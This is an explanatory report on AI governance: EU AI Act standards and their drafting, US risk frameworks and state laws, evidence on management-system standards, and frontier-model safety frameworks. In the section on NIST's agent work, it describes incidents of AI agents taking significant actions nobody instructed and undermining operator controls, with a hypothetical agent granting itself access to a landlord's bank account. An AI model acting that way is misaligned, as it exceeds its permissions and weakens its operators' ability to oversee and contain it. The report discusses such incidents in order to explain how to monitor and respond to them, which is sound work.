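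The presumption is narrow because EN 18286 is a management-system standard for Article 17, covering how a provider organises its design work, testing, documentation and monitoring. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), written from the point of view of ANEC, a consumer organisation that helped develop the standard, promises "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". The standard may well provide some, but the company with the CV tool could follow it in full and still sell a tool that rejects a third of suitable applicants, as long as it had a procedure for measuring this and followed it. Audits of management systems also missed the fraud at PIP.

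The standards for accuracy, data and the other requirements were still under development in late October. If they are published by mid-2027, providers of CV tools will have about six months to apply them.

### Why the standards were late

CEN and CENELEC gave the member states their own explanation for the delay in slides, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). They cited the complexity of the subject, the lack of earlier standards of this kind, the need for consensus and the number of experts who had never drafted a standard.

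The need for consensus among so many people slows JTC 21's work, but it cannot fully explain why the committee finished EN 18286 and not the other standards, since the same rules applied to all of them. CEN and CENELEC say that JTC 21 has had wider participation than any previous European work on AI standards, and every additional participant can raise objections that others have to discuss.

The subject matter probably explains more. Quality management is an old field, and the drafters could borrow from standards for other industries. They had no comparable model for testing whether a hiring tool is accurate enough or whether a recruiter can oversee it effectively. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Such problems are to be expected when experts do not yet agree on how to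 measure something, though inexperienced drafters could also have caused them.

CEN could also have saved time by adopting as a European standard ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard published in 2023, but the Commission judged it unsuitable because it treats risk differently from the Act. ISO's management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore control its own risk of losing customers well while its software harmed people who were never its customers, such as job applicants.

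The deadlines were partly to blame. The Commission originally allowed 23 months, while ISO normally allows 36 and the Commission puts the European average at six years. EN 18286 took about 38 months from the first request to publication, which is quick for a standards body. The legislators could have known how long standards usually take when they chose August 2026.

### How much control the Commission keeps

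In *James Elliott*, the Court of Justice relied on the Commission's supervision of harmonised standards, so the Commission cannot easily disclaim responsibility for them. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory cited the judgment in its complaint about the AI standards, and the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to explain its role.

In its reply, the European Commission accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting. CEN and CENELEC send it a progress report every six months. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act. They attended meetings and explained the law but had no vote and did not draft. About a dozen officials took part in the February 2025 review. The Commission also decided to use its own staff instead of outside consultants to assess the finished AI standards.

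The Commission also insisted that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows the correct procedure and matches the law. In practice, it can still shape that content without taking responsibility for the wording. When an official tells a working group that a draft is too vague for the Commission to cite, the experts have a strong reason to rewrite it, because few companies would want a standard that doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

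The Commission's main alternative is to write common specifications. It told the Ombudswoman that it had no plans to do so, but might reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It added that it could issue guidance to fill gaps in the meantime. This weakened any threat to replace a slow committee. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* describes JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, where the Commission could do little more than stress how urgent the "long-overdue" standards were.

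### Can a technical committee decide questions of fundamental rights?

Gornet and Maxwell point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the AI Act, unlike the EU's other digital laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, follows the method of product safety law. But the Act is also meant to protect fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. They and other critics doubt that a technical committee can properly settle questions about such rights.

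The CV tool shows why. The company tested it on 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women. Recruiters considered 240 of the men and 160 of the women suitable. The tool found 85% of the suitable men but only 72.5% of the suitable women, which most people would call unfair. If the company adjusted the tool to find 80% of the suitable applicants of each sex, and 64% of the people it passed on were still suitable in both groups, it would pass on 300 men and 200 women.

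The tool is fair by one definition because suitable men and suitable women have the same chance of being selected, but unfair by another because it selects women at only two-thirds of the rate for men. A long-standing rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. To pass equal numbers, the company would have to reject more suitable men or pass more women whom the recruiters considered unsuitable. The recruiters might also have been biased, in which case the figures of 240 and 160 would reflect that bias.

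No laboratory measurement can show which definition is right. Engineers who write a helmet standard also make a value judgement when they decide how much risk of injury is tolerable, but they can at least agree on what an injury is. Under European discrimination law, an employer may sometimes justify a practice that disadvantages women if it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Courts consider this case by case, and a fixed ratio in a standard could not take context into account in the same way.

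The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in a January letter that fundamental rights "might appear as a new challenge" for product safety law. But it said that it had told CEN and CENELEC in its request to gather expertise on rights, and that more rights organisations were taking part than in standards work on any other product. These organisations include Equinet, which represents national equality bodies, and 5Rights, a children's rights group.

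These safeguards are useful, but they concern who takes part in the choice, while the critics object to the committee making it at all. The European Ombudsman saw similar stakes when opening the inquiry, noting that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and rights as well as technical ones.

A committee could try to avoid the choice by requiring the provider to measure both kinds of difference, publish them and justify its decision. This would give courts and applicants better evidence than they have now. But if the standard creates a presumption of conformity with the requirement on bias, the presumption would protect the provider whichever definition it chose, and authorities would have to prove its choice wrong. The objection is therefore strong for any standard that defines acceptable bias or acceptable risk to rights, and much weaker for those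 on logging, documentation and cybersecurity. The harm from a bad definition would also be limited, because rejected applicants can still sue under ordinary discrimination law, which the presumption does not affect.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to count the members of JTC 21 and identified 143 people (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). It found that 55% of them represented companies or consultancies, and that nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies.

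The Commission had no official statistics of its own and cited a different source, a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission added that companies are the main users of the standards and have much of the necessary expertise.

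Both counts could be correct. Corporate Europe Observatory's 55% consisted of 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies. If most of the consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, companies would make up only 38% of the group. How much of the group represents companies therefore depends on whom the consultants work for. Outsiders cannot find that out, because the committee's online platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert.

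Head counts are also a poor measure of influence. An expert whose employer pays for several days of drafting a month will usually shape a text more than one who attends an occasional meeting. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the trade unions lead the inclusiveness group. The EU funds part of this participation through yearly grants that average €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, €1.37 million to ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions, but the grants cover all their standards work, and AI is a small part of it. The environmental coalition ECOS receives €833,000 and appears to follow the AI work without contributing much to it.

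The evidence does not show that large technology companies control the committee. It does show that the public has no reliable way to check.

### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the committee's membership and minutes, and to have consultants name their clients. Ombudswoman Anjinho began her investigation on 26 September 2025 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025).

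The secrecy comes partly from the standards bodies' rules. Participants may not reveal who else took part, or those people's employers, without consent, and working documents must stay inside the organisations that cooperate on them. There is a reasonable case for these rules, because engineers may speak more frankly and concede points more easily if competitors cannot quote them.

The Commission also argued that the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling on public access did not apply, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it. Until then, drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anyone who wants to influence a standard can comment during the public enquiry.

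This may be a correct reading of the judgment, but under it people can read the text only when it is mostly too late to change it. The enquiry comes after the drafters have settled the main choices, and the October 2025 shortcut weakened it further. It is also unclear from this argument why a list of members and their employers would harm sales of the finished standard.

Anjinho announced the outcome on 27 November 2026, asking the Commission to make sure that the standards bodies work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to act, so the effect depends on the Commission's response. The Commission could write conditions on openness into future requests. Any change will probably come too late to affect the drafting of most current AI standards.

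### What the standards may cost small companies

*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI applications, including Mistral, which builds language models, and Helsing, a defence company. The study examined how such organisations, especially start-ups and small companies, were preparing for standards that were still in draft. The interviews are good evidence of what worries these companies but weaker evidence of what compliance will cost, because nobody could price an unfinished standard and because Mistral and Helsing have far more money than a typical start-up.

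The worry is still plausible. A large company can spread the cost of a compliance team over many products and send staff to help write the standard. The small company with the CV tool has to read perhaps ten documents, collect test data for groups it has never counted and keep the records up to date, all for one product. It can ignore the standards, but it would then have to invent and defend its own tests, which could cost more.

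The amended Act lets all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality-management duty in a simplified way, which the original allowed only for companies with fewer than ten employees. The rulings on public access should also let them read EN 18286 for free, now that the Commission has cited it. But both measures concern quality management, the one area that already has a standard. The company still has no harmonised standard for the parts it would find hardest to work out alone, such as how many suitable applicants its tool may reject and how to test for bias.

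## Voluntary AI risk frameworks in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. American companies that want to manage the risks of an AI system mostly turn to two voluntary documents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops standards and measurement methods but does not regulate, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that the European Commission later judged unsuitable for the AI Act, in December 2023. Both documents describe how a company should organise its work on risk but do not limit how dangerous the product may be.

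### A repairs assistant under both texts

Suppose a software company sells landlords an assistant that reads tenants' repair messages and decides which problems need someone the same night, such as a smell of gas, and which can wait, such as a dripping tap.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sorts a company's risk management work into four functions and divides these into 72 more specific outcomes. ISO/IEC 42001 covers many of the same topics, in the order that ISO uses for all its management system standards.

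| NIST function | What the company might do | Nearest part of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Make one executive responsible, train staff and write down how many missed emergencies it will tolerate | Leadership, AI policy and assigned roles |
| Map | Describe who will use the assistant and how it could fail, for example when a tenant writes in poor English | Risk assessment, and an assessment of the system's impact on people |
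| Measure | Test it on old messages and track its mistakes after launch | Monitoring and internal audit |
| Manage | Decide whether to launch, send doubtful messages to a person and plan how to switch the assistant off | Risk treatment and corrective action |

The company tests the assistant on 1,000 old messages, 50 of which experienced caretakers consider emergencies. The assistant misses three of the 50, or 6%. If tenants send 40,000 messages a month with the same share of emergencies, it will miss about 120 a month.

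NIST's AI Risk Management Framework advises companies to stop developing or using a system whose risks are unacceptable, but it does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves that decision to the company, requiring it to set its own criteria for acceptable risk.

The main practical difference between NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 is who checks compliance. NIST issues no certificates, so a company declares for itself that it follows the framework. For ISO/IEC 42001, a company can hire a certification body, whose auditors interview staff, sample records and review the company's reasons for using or omitting each of the standard's 38 listed controls. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a visit every year. The auditors do not test the AI system themselves. Suppose two companies sell assistants that detect emergencies in users' messages. A company that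 had decided to tolerate missing 10% of emergencies could pass, while a competitor that promised to miss no more than 1% but missed 2% would have to explain the shortfall, even though its product was safer.

### Defences in Texas and Colorado

Some states have tried to encourage companies to use such frameworks by offering them a legal defence. In 2018, Ohio gave companies that follow NIST's cybersecurity framework, or a similar one, a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data.

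The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, applies the idea to AI. It prohibits a short list of mostly intentional acts, such as deploying an AI system to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these prohibitions, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. A company that doesn't do so faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one.

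The Act presumes that the company used reasonable care, so the attorney general has to prove otherwise. A company also "may not be found liable" if it discovers the violation through feedback, through testing, by following state agencies' guidelines or through "an internal review process". The internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 supplement to the framework, or with another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably qualify.

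The enacted wording does not make substantial compliance a defence in its own right, although the law firm DLA Piper (2025) presented it as one. Suppose a manager at a large landlord sets the repairs assistant to put messages from tenants of one nationality at the back of the queue. If the landlord's own review uncovers this, the defence depends on substantial compliance with the NIST profile. If a tenant's complaint or a test reveals it, the landlord has a defence even if it has not followed the profile. If the landlord never discovers it, even perfect compliance provides no defence under this clause.

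The Act does not say who must prove these facts, but defendants normally have to prove a defence. The landlord would probably have to show how it found the violation and, where the clause requires it, that it substantially complied. Because NIST does not certify anyone, the landlord would have to rely on its own records.

The defence also gives less protection than it seems to, because the prohibitions are narrow. For example, none of them covers an assistant that misses a gas leak through carelessness. A tenant injured by the leak would sue for negligence, and in that suit following a framework is only evidence of care.

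The Texas defence cites the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, an undated reference, so NIST can change the defence by revising the profile. Politics can influence NIST's revisions. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework.

Colorado's 2024 act offered a more valuable defence, because companies could break the law through carelessness as well as malice. The act required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. A company had a defence if it could prove that it had found and fixed the violation and otherwise followed the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

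The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state postponed it from February to 30 June 2026 and that, after a federal lawsuit, the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027 unless a challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law gives people information and other rights when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them.

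The replacement dropped the duty of care, the annual impact assessments, the required risk-management programme and the defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The law firm plays down the loss of the defences, and with these duties gone, the defences would indeed have had little use. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, which it also sees in federal pressure on the states and in the EU's own delay. The change removed the broadest legal reward that any state had offered for following the two frameworks.

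### Buyers and insurers

Customers can require compliance with a framework by contract, even where no law does. A large landlord, for example, could require its software supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and losing the certificate would then be a breach of contract. Microsoft already asks some of its AI suppliers for this certificate. A company that falsely advertises compliance also risks action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive claims.

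The federal government is a powerful buyer of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. Agencies that need evidence for these steps will ask their suppliers, who may find it easiest to organise their answers around a recognised framework. The supplier has to satisfy the agency, unlike in Texas, where the attorney general has to make a case against the company.

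Insurers could set safety standards for AI and inspect against them, as the Hartford company did for boilers, but they are only starting. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has written its own standard for AI agents and links insurance to an audit against it. Unlike Hartford, AI insurers have few records of past losses, so they can't yet know whether certified companies deserve lower premiums.

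### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Texas's defence will last only as long as the state law that provides it, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the president signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws. The order also denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. It also reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

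An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law can override one (preemption), but that takes an act of Congress or an agency using powers that Congress gave it. In July the FTC sought comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's was "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no such power. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal singled out a Colorado law that the state had already repealed.

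None of these moves had produced a statute by the end of November 2026. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states kept legislating. The pressure has still had an effect, since Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

Congress is considering several versions of preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That could affect laws such as California's SB 53, which covers frontier models. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. Texas's list of prohibited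 acts would probably survive too, since it falls outside the three restricted areas. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and impose a federal duty of care.

On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only those state laws that are weaker than it. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves its prospects. Someone would then have to decide which laws are stricter, which is hard when one state requires an audit and another rewards companies for following a framework.

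### NIST's work on AI agents

NIST wrote its framework before companies began to rely on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. In February 2026 it started an initiative on standards for agents. One problem is identity. Suppose the repairs assistant becomes an agent that books plumbers and pays them. If it uses a caretaker's login, the records won't show whether the agent or the caretaker approved a bill. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) addresses this subject as part of a NIST series on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act.

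In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a more urgent document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, in response to incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had told them to do. NIST's contribution came from its AI centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute and now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. The document uses that term for AI systems generally.

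It covers agents that undermine their operator's controls by taking significant actions they weren't instructed to take. The repairs agent would qualify if it gave itself access to the landlord's bank account to pay a plumber faster. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to monitor for unexpected activity, protect the monitoring systems, preserve evidence, shut the activity down and check that containment works before restarting the agent. Companies should also notify the people affected, the government and the public.

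These practices are more specific than the 2023 framework and address a hazard it barely covered. However, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) notes that all ten are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government. Companies have the most reason not to notify the government when an incident is embarrassing.

### Do management-system standards make anything safer?

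Nobody appears to have measured whether following ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework reduces harm. The best available evidence comes from similar but older standards and programmes.

The main difficulty is selection, because companies that seek certification may already be safer than others. Suppose certified factories have three injuries a year per 100 workers and other factories have five. If the certified factories had 3.75 before they applied, and the rate elsewhere has not changed, certification prevented 20% of injuries rather than the 40% that the current gap suggests, since part of that gap existed before certification. Researchers therefore match each certified company with a similar uncertified one and compare how both change over time.

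In 2010, David Levine and Michael Toffel studied the effects of ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, in nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted it were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. They also became slightly more likely to report no injuries in a year, but the total cost of their injuries did not detectably change. ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, so this is weak evidence against management systems in general, but it does suggest that orderly procedures do little for safety unless safety is their purpose.

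OHSAS 18001 was a workplace safety standard that ISO has since replaced with its own. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied it using confidential injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and certification then cut injuries and illnesses by about 20% compared with matched workplaces. This is the most encouraging result in the literature, and the effect is large enough to take seriously, although matching cannot rule out that a new safety-minded manager brought in both the certificate and the improvement.

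The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had much worse results. The industry's American trade association introduced it in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but in the early years no outsider checked compliance and the association expelled nobody for breaking the codes. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members' and non-members' toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, adjusted for the size and type of plant. Here the dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

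Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, covering 1988 to 2001, complicates that conclusion. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 16% relative to similar plants, but cut its accidents by 69%. A plausible reason for the difference is that accidents can damage the company's own plant, while most of the pollution affects its neighbours.

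On that reasoning, ISO/IEC 42001 should work best where failures hurt the AI company itself, for example when a faulty assistant loses it customers, and less well where they harm people who never chose the product, such as a tenant whose landlord bought it. There are other reasons to expect less than 20%. Factories must record injuries, so managers can see whether a new procedure works, but hardly anyone counts harm from AI systems in a comparable way. Workplace safety auditors also draw on decades of experience, and factories change less between yearly visits than software does.

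Selection matters to a government that wants to make certification compulsory. When certification is voluntary, a landlord can use it to choose a careful supplier, whether or not certification made the supplier careful. If every company must be certified, the certificate no longer identifies the careful ones, and certification helps only if it makes companies more careful. That effect may be smaller for companies that never wanted to be certified.

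### Private standards as the "second-best" option

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make the fullest case for relying on voluntary private standards anyway. Their argument has six main steps:

1. Detailed specifications for AI are inevitable, because auditors, customers and courts need something to judge a system against. The choice is who writes them.
2. No real institution is democratic, expert, fast and cheap to enforce all at once. Private standards should therefore compete with regulation as it actually works, and not with an ideal.
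3. Each form of regulation has a serious weakness. Detailed mandates force everyone to copy the regulator's mistakes. Performance rules need measurable results, which AI often lacks. Broad duties leave small companies guessing.
4. Developers see failures first, and agencies struggle to hire people with the same knowledge when new AI PhDs can earn up to $800,000.
5. Committees can adapt faster. ChatGPT forced the EU to overhaul its draft AI Act. DeepSeek's R1 model then reportedly matched leading Western models with much less computing power, which undermined laws that identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them.
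6. Users can abandon a poor standard for a better one, as they chose Wi-Fi over Bluetooth for home networks, and standards cross borders more easily than laws.

Government would keep a supporting role. It would punish companies that break their promises, prevent collusion and hold regulation in reserve.

Companies may have little reason to adopt a standard that costs them money, as Mueller and Yoo concede for standards on bias. But they argue that companies fear stricter regulation, that discrimination and negligence law already apply to AI, and that the public would criticise any company that chose the weaker of two rival standards. Britain's experience with connected devices suggests that these pressures can be slow to work. A federal campaign to strip the states of their AI laws also weakens the pressure on companies by making the threat of regulation less believable.

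On industry capture, they accept that large companies can afford full-time standards staff and charities cannot. But industry dominates public rulemaking too. They cite a finding that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. They also expect chip makers, model developers and application companies to check one another, and suggest requiring consensus within each group of participants so that a majority could not outvote civil society.

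Rivalry between companies offers little protection when they all prefer a lax test. Giving each group a separate veto would also give manufacturers one. UL's failed votes on table saws show that it can already be hard to get a costly safety requirement through a committee. Mueller and Yoo themselves criticise ISO and IEC because outsiders can take part only through national bodies, and because ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs to read.

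They answer the charge of vagueness by arguing that standards turn broad principles such as fairness into measures that people can verify, but few existing AI standards do this. They call NIST's framework and its supplements "at most, only a first step", and note that ISO and IEC have concentrated on management and terminology. Their argument therefore depends largely on standards that nobody has written yet.

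The third step of the argument makes that a bigger problem than they acknowledge. If AI's risks are too complicated for a regulator to measure, a private committee would struggle to measure them too, as the European committee on AI standards found. They could plausibly reply that specialists in one field, such as medical AI, are more likely than a general regulator to find a good measure, but this supports narrow product standards more than general frameworks like NIST's. They also warn against writing standards too early, citing ISO's elaborate 1980s plan for computer networks, which lost to simpler internet protocols that engineers had already tried.

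Mueller and Yoo mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation and, for reasons of length, leave aside combinations of the two. American boiler safety has combined them for a century. Purely voluntary standards would compare less favorably with a mixed system than with the slow, poorly informed regulator that Mueller and Yoo use.

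## Frontier AI models: codes of practice, company frameworks and new statutes

A company that sells a repairs assistant usually rents the AI model inside it from a developer such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI instead of training its own. These developers' most capable systems are called frontier models. The developers have largely written their own safety rules, and legislators have recently begun to give those rules legal force.

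Cihon (2019) argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that international bodies such as ISO could coordinate AI developers where national rules fell short. Countries that compete for AI companies may be reluctant to regulate them, whereas standards bodies had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. A laboratory that publicly committed to a standard would also show its rivals something of how it worked without publishing its research, and this might build trust between them. Governments, large buyers and treaties could then enforce the standard.

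Cihon also argued that market forces do little to promote standards for fundamental research, because a training experiment has no customer. They do encourage companies to follow product standards, since a hospital, for example, can refuse to buy a diagnostic tool without a certificate. AI researchers and outsiders would have to push for research standards deliberately, but the laboratories most concerned about the risks were absent from the standards committees.

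### Safety frameworks that companies write themselves

Developers wrote their own safety frameworks instead. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, traces the idea in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* to its own 2023 proposal that developers publish how they would keep severe risks at an acceptable level. Anthropic issued the first such framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised governments that they would publish one too. Twelve companies had published one by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six that had promised a framework but not published it, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Alibaba and DeepSeek had never promised one.

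A typical framework contains if-then commitments. Suppose a developer gives 40 people with no training in biology a harmless planning task that resembles one step in making a weapon. Half use the new model and half use only a search engine. The framework might state that if the model's users succeed twice as often, the developer will not release the model until its filters block 99% of dangerous requests in a separate test. The first test measures how dangerous the model is, and the second how well the safeguard works. A good framework would also explain why 99% is enough.

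A company can write such a framework in weeks and cover hazards that no committee has studied. But nobody outside the company has to agree to it, and the company can rewrite it.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules but not its separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, the provider of a model with "systemic risk" has had to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

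The Act relies on a code of practice to spell out these duties until there is a harmonised standard. Independent experts led the drafting, with about 1,000 participants, and the European Commission published the code in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter asks a provider to:

1. Write a framework for managing systemic risk and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
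2. Analyse the risks of each model, always including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.
3. Compare the results with risk levels that the provider has defined in advance, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable.
4. Apply safeguards against misuse and theft, and in most cases let independent evaluators test the model.
5. Send the AI Office a report on the model before release.
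6. Report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The code sets precise documentation requirements and deadlines, but it lets each provider decide the central question of how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that decision.

About two dozen companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and it can take their commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, and can expect more questions from the Commission.

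Following the code counts only as evidence of compliance, because the Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. The Commission's existing request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems, and the Commission does not appear to have requested a standard for general-purpose models. The code may therefore have to serve in place of a standard for years.

Providers can be fined for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the code. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the high-risk rules, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. No fine or formal finding against a provider appears to have become public by early December.

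### SB 53: California holds companies to their word

California took a different approach in SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

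The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally. It must also describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but the company need not adopt any standards. If NIST published a good test for biological risk, a developer could decline to use it, though its framework might make the omission easier to notice.

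SB 53 penalizes broken commitments much more severely. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to follow its own framework, does not publish the required documents, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The developer that promised to block 99% of dangerous requests would break the law by releasing a model whose filters blocked only 97%. If it had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the attorney general would struggle to prove a violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

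This gives a company a reason to promise less. SB 53 partly offsets this incentive by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a company can legally weaken a promise but must do so publicly. Companies might also keep their more ambitious promises in other documents. In December 2025, the month before the law took effect, Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" alongside its existing Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues considered more comprehensive. It is unclear whether a court would hold a company to both kinds of document.

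The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that uses the violation as evidence of carelessness, could cost far more.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

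New York's amended act follows California's closely. The amendments dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which was a vague but powerful rule about outcomes, and kept the duty to publish a framework and follow it. Penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, whereas California allows 15 days unless lives are in immediate danger. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will supervise developers and report every year. The office can make rules, so it could make the requirements more precise without waiting for the legislature.

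In both states, much of what the law requires of a company depends on what the company has written.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They based 65 criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results.

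Anthropic scored highest, with an average of 34% across the four areas (26%, 21%, 41% and 49%). OpenAI scored 33%, G42 of Abu Dhabi 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. These scores predate the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

The low totals partly reflect a demanding benchmark, but a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Companies can borrow audit committees and risk officers from other industries, whereas nobody has a mature method for estimating how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe. The European committee on AI standards also made faster progress on management practices, finishing its standard on quality management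 first.

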